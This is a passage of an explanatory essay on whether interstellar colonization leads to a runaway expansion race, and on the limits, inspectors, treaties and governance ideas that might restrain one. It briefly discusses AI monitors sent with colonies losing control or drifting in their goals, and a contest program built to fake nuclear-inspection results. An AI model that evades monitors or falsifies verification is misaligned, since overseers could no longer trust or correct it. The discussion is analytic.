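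*Space races* adds that a group with a large enough head start can escape for good by settling galaxies beyond its pursuers' reachability horizon, even if it expands more slowly than they do. *Outrunning the law* (Armstrong, Sandberg and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2015) considers what happens when law enforcers chase criminals through space or powerful groups try to restrain weaker ones. It concludes that competing groups would most likely either flee at a large fraction of light speed or expand en masse to claim as much as possible.

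A fugitive that stops is much easier to catch. If the probe flying at 0.99c lands after 34.5 light-years, the pursuer arrives less than ten years later. At the worked example's growth rates, the new colony would then have about 22 times the resources it landed with and would need another 38 years before it could build a single probe. The pursuer must still know where to look, and it must be able to defeat the colony when it arrives.

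Colonies that change their minds after landing are harder to deal with. Suppose a colony at distance D light-years decides on arrival to break the rules. The news takes D years to reach the centre, and a fleet travelling at half the speed of light takes another 2D years to reach the colony. The colony launches its own probes after 191 years, so the fleet arrives in time only if 3D is less than 191. This limits D to about 64 light-years, which is less than two hops. With ships that flew at almost the speed of light, the limit would be about 95 light-years.

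### Limits and checks on board

Because the centre can exert control only over a short distance, most remedies are carried by the probe itself. The simplest is a built-in limit, such as a maximum speed, a minimum building time or a cap on the number of copies. It needs no messages from home, and accurate copying can preserve it as long as the colonies keep interpreting it the same way.

A limit on expansion speed is vulnerable because selection favors any lineage that loses it. If the limit held colonies to half the fastest sustainable speed in the worked example, a lineage that lost it would be a full hop ahead after about 520 years, or two generations.

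Sealed copies of the original mind could inspect the colony's plans before each launch, as well as undoing goal drift at each landing. If three copies inspected the plans independently and each missed one deviation in a hundred, all three would miss one in a million. If goal drift affected 100,000 colonies in the Galaxy, as in the earlier example, the expected number that got past the inspectors would be 0.1. But copies of one mind probably share blind spots. If a shared blind spot hid one deviation in a thousand, 100 colonies would get through.

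Inspectors also block some colonies by mistake. If each wrongly blocked 1 per cent, about 3 per cent of colonies would never launch, and the lineage would need 3 per cent more surviving probes per colony to keep up its numbers. Providing them would reduce frontier speed by only about 0.3 per cent, but over the width of the Galaxy the lineage would fall some 330 light-years, or nearly ten hops, behind a rival without inspectors.

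If the travellers are people, or minds that are harder to inspect, a separate monitor could go with them. Replying to Stone, a commenter called Buck suggested sending AI monitors with every mission to force the travellers to obey the law. Lukas Finnveden agreed in the same discussion. He thinks interstellar colonization is so slow and difficult that very capable AIs will probably exist first and have plenty of time to find good solutions, provided people have learned to make AIs that share their aims.

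A monitor would be more reliable than a human garrison, which would be as isolated from home as the colonists and might well side with them. But in the worked example, a colony's resources grow a millionfold between landing and launch, so a monitor that stayed the size of a probe could soon lose control. A monitor that grew with the colony would in effect govern it, and the monitor's own goals could drift.

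### Neighbours that police one another

Nearby colonies can respond sooner than the centre. If a colony breaks the rules as soon as it lands, a neighbour 34.5 light-years away learns of it after 34.5 years. The neighbour's fleet arrives 69 years after that, which is 87 years before the offender's first launch.

The fleet may arrive too weak to defeat the offender, which by then has about 26,000 units of resources. A neighbour that sends a normal launch of 1,000 probes can expect one to survive the trip, and that probe took 1,000 units to build. To land a force equal to the offender's resources, the neighbour would have to send 26 times as many probes as usual. Several neighbours could share the burden, but each would fall behind colonies that left the policing to others. Weapons that destroy from a distance might need fewer resources, if the offender could not dodge them.

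Hanson does expect neighbours to cooperate in some circumstances. A very intense race might favour what he calls threads. A thread is the volume of space that a group of cooperating colonists and their descendants occupy as they advance, and it ends in a patch of the frontier. Inside it, the colonists avoid aiming at the same oases and join forces against predators and outsiders. This spares them the losses from crowding, except along the thread's surface.

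Cooperation of this kind would not slow expansion. Threads that perform better gradually take over more of the frontier, so selection acts on whole threads much as it does on single lineages. A thread whose members agreed to save resources by advancing more slowly would shrink.

### Treaties between rivals

Groups with different aims would have to bargain, and Assadi explains why rational parties often fail to reach a deal that would benefit them all. Suppose two countries agree that the first would have a 60 per cent chance of winning a war, and they consider giving it 60 per cent of the disputed resources instead of fighting. The second country has reason to refuse, because the resources would make the first stronger, and it might then demand more. Nobody can enforce a deal between sovereign states the way a national court enforces a contract between firms.

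One way to enforce an agreement is to have each party deposit something valuable that it forfeits if it cheats. Researchers have proposed this for environmental treaties, and Assadi thinks it could work for peace treaties too. This method works poorly for interstellar settlers, because a deposit held at home deters them only while they still want something from home.

Rivals could also build "treaty bots" together, an idea Assadi takes from Bostrom and Shulman. These robots would enforce an agreement on their own, so every mission could carry one that both sides trusted. But either side might tamper with the design. In 2015, the Underhanded C Contest asked programmers to write software for nuclear inspections that looked legitimate but gave false results. The winning program changed how much of the data it analysed, so that an object with very little nuclear material passed as a warhead and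 a country could get credit for dismantling a fake. A programming language that allows mathematical proofs about programs might have blocked this trick, but the two sides could still misinterpret what the program was supposed to do.

Some writers expect advanced AIs to solve the problem by showing one another their code. Assadi is not convinced, because if such AIs resemble today's neural networks, they may understand their own inner workings no better than we understand our brains.

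Rivals could agree to a treaty before launch that divides the sky into cones, one for each group, so that no group would gain by racing another to a star. Trespassing would also be easier to recognize than excessive speed. But the cones would not stop lineages within a group from racing each other, and a trespasser that landed first could be as hard to evict as any other settler.

A treaty can also be self-enforcing if each party promises to hold back only while the others do. In the worked example, colonies that set aside half their resources advance at 0.124c, and all-out racers at 0.133c. Cheating gains little because the other party can race too once it finds out. If that takes 1,000 years, the cheater has gained only about 9 light-years, a quarter of a hop. But a locust has no use for the resources the treaty saves, and a party that wrongly suspects a breach could restart the race for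 everyone.

### Why every launcher has to be covered

A treaty among most of the possible launchers protects the unclaimed stars only until one of the others launches. If 1,000 independent groups can launch and each has a one-in-a-million chance per year of breaking the ban, the chance that at least one will break it is 0.1 per cent in any year and about 63 per cent over a thousand years.

Many groups might be able to launch probes. A full swarm of solar collectors could launch all of Armstrong and Sandberg's fusion probes in six hours, so a faction that controlled a thousandth of it could do the same in about eight months. A ban would therefore have to cover everyone with access to a large energy supply, not only governments, as well as every colony founded later.

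A common system of government can be spread too thinly, and it can also reach settlers too late. Stone thinks later missions could probably catch the first settlers and invite them to join such a system. He told Finnveden that this would be much harder if those settlers had already built self-replicating probes, because there would then be many fugitives to catch.

A central power might instead settle everything first. If it claimed every reachable star, latecomers would have nothing to race for, and if settled stars are easy to defend, it would not need to chase anyone. A larger share of resources would make this strategy possible, just as it makes a group likely to win a race.

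But the power would be doing what it wanted to stop others from doing, on the largest possible scale. It would have to settle its rules before launch, because later corrections would have to catch up with probes that might be flying at nearly the speed of light. There would also be gaps wherever its probes failed. Rivals who saw the preparations would have good reason to set out at once.

### What a strong defence would protect

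Assadi names three conditions that could each keep competition from deciding the future: a world government, strong coordination among many parties, or a strong advantage for defenders. Only a defensive advantage works without agreement, because a group that can ignore its competitors and still keep what it has can stop competing whenever it likes. Assadi compares such groups to hunter-gatherers on remote islands such as the Andamans. Farmers took over the continents, but the islanders kept their way of life because nobody could yet reach them by ship.

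He also shows how confident one would have to be to dismiss the danger. Suppose someone gives each of the three conditions an even chance of existing if the earlier ones do not. If competition always wins when all three are missing, that person should put the chance of a future almost nobody would have chosen at one in eight or more.

Distance helps the defenders. An attacker 34.5 light-years away sees its target as it was 34.5 years ago, and even a laser beam takes another 34.5 years to arrive. Finnveden mentioned the argument that a beam narrow enough to do damage at such a range would miss anything that moved unpredictably. A habitat that accelerated at only a billionth of Earth's gravity throughout those 69 years would end up about 23 million kilometres from where the attacker expected it, 60 times the distance to the Moon. Planets and stars cannot dodge in this way, so settlers who depend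 on them are more exposed.

Finnveden is not very confident in the argument, but he puts the chance that attackers have the advantage at less than 50 per cent. Stone assumed in 2025 that the most powerful technology would favour destruction, but he now leans towards defence.

A defensive advantage protects only what settlers already hold. The empty oases ahead still go to whoever arrives first, and a colony that breaks an agreement is as safe behind its defences as a peaceful one. Strong defences therefore make it safer to stop racing, but they also make it harder to enforce an agreement that everyone stop. Assadi adds that groups might have to consume less now to be secure later, as patient settlers do, and he is unsure whether they would.

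### Whether colonies would fight

Torres, a writer on existential risk, expects colonies to fight even if nobody wants a war. In a 2018 Nautilus article, Torres argued that settlers on different worlds would diverge through natural selection, changes they made to their own bodies and minds, and separate cultures. They would find one another ever harder to understand. Each colony would arm itself for protection, and its neighbours would take this as preparation for an attack and arm in turn. Scholars of international relations call this the security dilemma.

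On Earth, a state with police and courts can end such a spiral. Torres doubts that a government could do so in space, because it could not respond in time. A ship traveling at a quarter of light speed would take about 80 years to reach the planet Gliese 581 d, 20.4 light-years away, and news of its arrival would take another 20 years to come back. Deterrence might also fail, because with billions of civilizations, the victim of an attack might not know whom to punish.

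*Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, a published reply to Torres, objects that Torres's argument treats all distances alike. It argues that delays of minutes or hours within the solar system are trivial, and that delays of years or decades between nearby stars are comparable to those in ancient empires, especially if people live much longer. In its view, only delays of millennia or more would have even some of the effects Torres fears. The comparison with empires is less reassuring for a frontier moving away at a tenth of the speed of light, because messages would have to catch up with it.

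The reply also describes interstellar war as pointless, because defenders could gather information, supply their forces and concentrate them far more easily, and an attacker could find billions of undefended stars instead. That would remove much of the motive for conquest, but the same search for undefended stars drives the race.

The reply's boldest claim is that the urge to expand and fill every niche comes from natural selection, and that minds that no longer reproduce biologically will have lost it. But Hanson's argument does not depend on biology, and part of the reply uses the same reasoning. It predicts that an AI that wanted only spaceships would easily defeat one that wanted only paperclips, and so would be more likely to fill the universe with its own values.

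### Whether anyone could govern a galaxy

Stone worries more about a single disaster that could end civilization across a galaxy than about a race. His examples include hostile self-replicating probes and vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the state of empty space that would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything in its path. He argues that even if any one star system is unlikely to cause such a disaster, one of them almost certainly will, given enough systems and time.

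To prevent this, he thinks a system of government would have to meet six conditions. It would have to:

- spread with settlers or ahead of them;
- be impossible to overthrow or evade;
- know every route to such a disaster or to suffering on an astronomical scale;
- observe any activity that might lead there;
- have the power to stop it;
- find emerging alien civilizations and bring them in, or work with them.

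Stone remarks that the third, fourth and fifth conditions basically describe God. He would ban interstellar travel until someone has solved the problem.

Toby Ord replied that he had long wanted humanity to bind all its settlements to a common constitution. It would forbid hostile acts, preparing advanced weapons for them, and improper attempts to seize new territory. But he had not noticed that even well-coordinated settlements multiply the risk of accidents. A galaxy with 100 billion settled systems accumulates 100 billion centuries of this risk every century.

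He illustrated this with a simple model in which each planet has, each century, a 10 per cent chance of destroying itself and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying all the others too. Survivors can resettle lost planets, so a few extra planets make civilization safer, and the risk is lowest at about six. With a million planets, the chance that one destroys everything is about 63 per cent per century.

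Preventing a race is easier than preventing Stone's disasters. One colony could ruin a galaxy by triggering vacuum decay, but a colony that decided to race would need many generations to take over the frontier, and its line would probably die out early. Rules that failed once in a billion landings might therefore keep a race from developing, even if they were useless against Stone's disasters, provided the other colonies responded to those that broke the rules.

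Ord suggested that most settlements could be incapable of causing a disaster. They might have no inhabitants and only collect energy for later use, or their inhabitants might live in virtual worlds with no way to affect anything outside. Such colonies also could not decide to join a race, as long as the machines that ran them stayed under control. Stone has since considered a limit on the resources that any one civilization may own. A more powerful enforcer or a coalition of neighbours would uphold the limit, but the enforcer might become a tyrant, and a few members of the coalition might ignore the limit.

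The danger of tyranny is also the main moral objection in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, the published reply to Torres. The paper argues that history's worst atrocities came from attempts to impose uniformity, not from diversity, and that suppressing diversity for the sake of peace is repugnant. A footnote adds that the same objection might apply to every realistic singleton. Stone acknowledges that his scheme sounds very authoritarian, and he hopes a long period of reflection before anyone leaves could produce something better.
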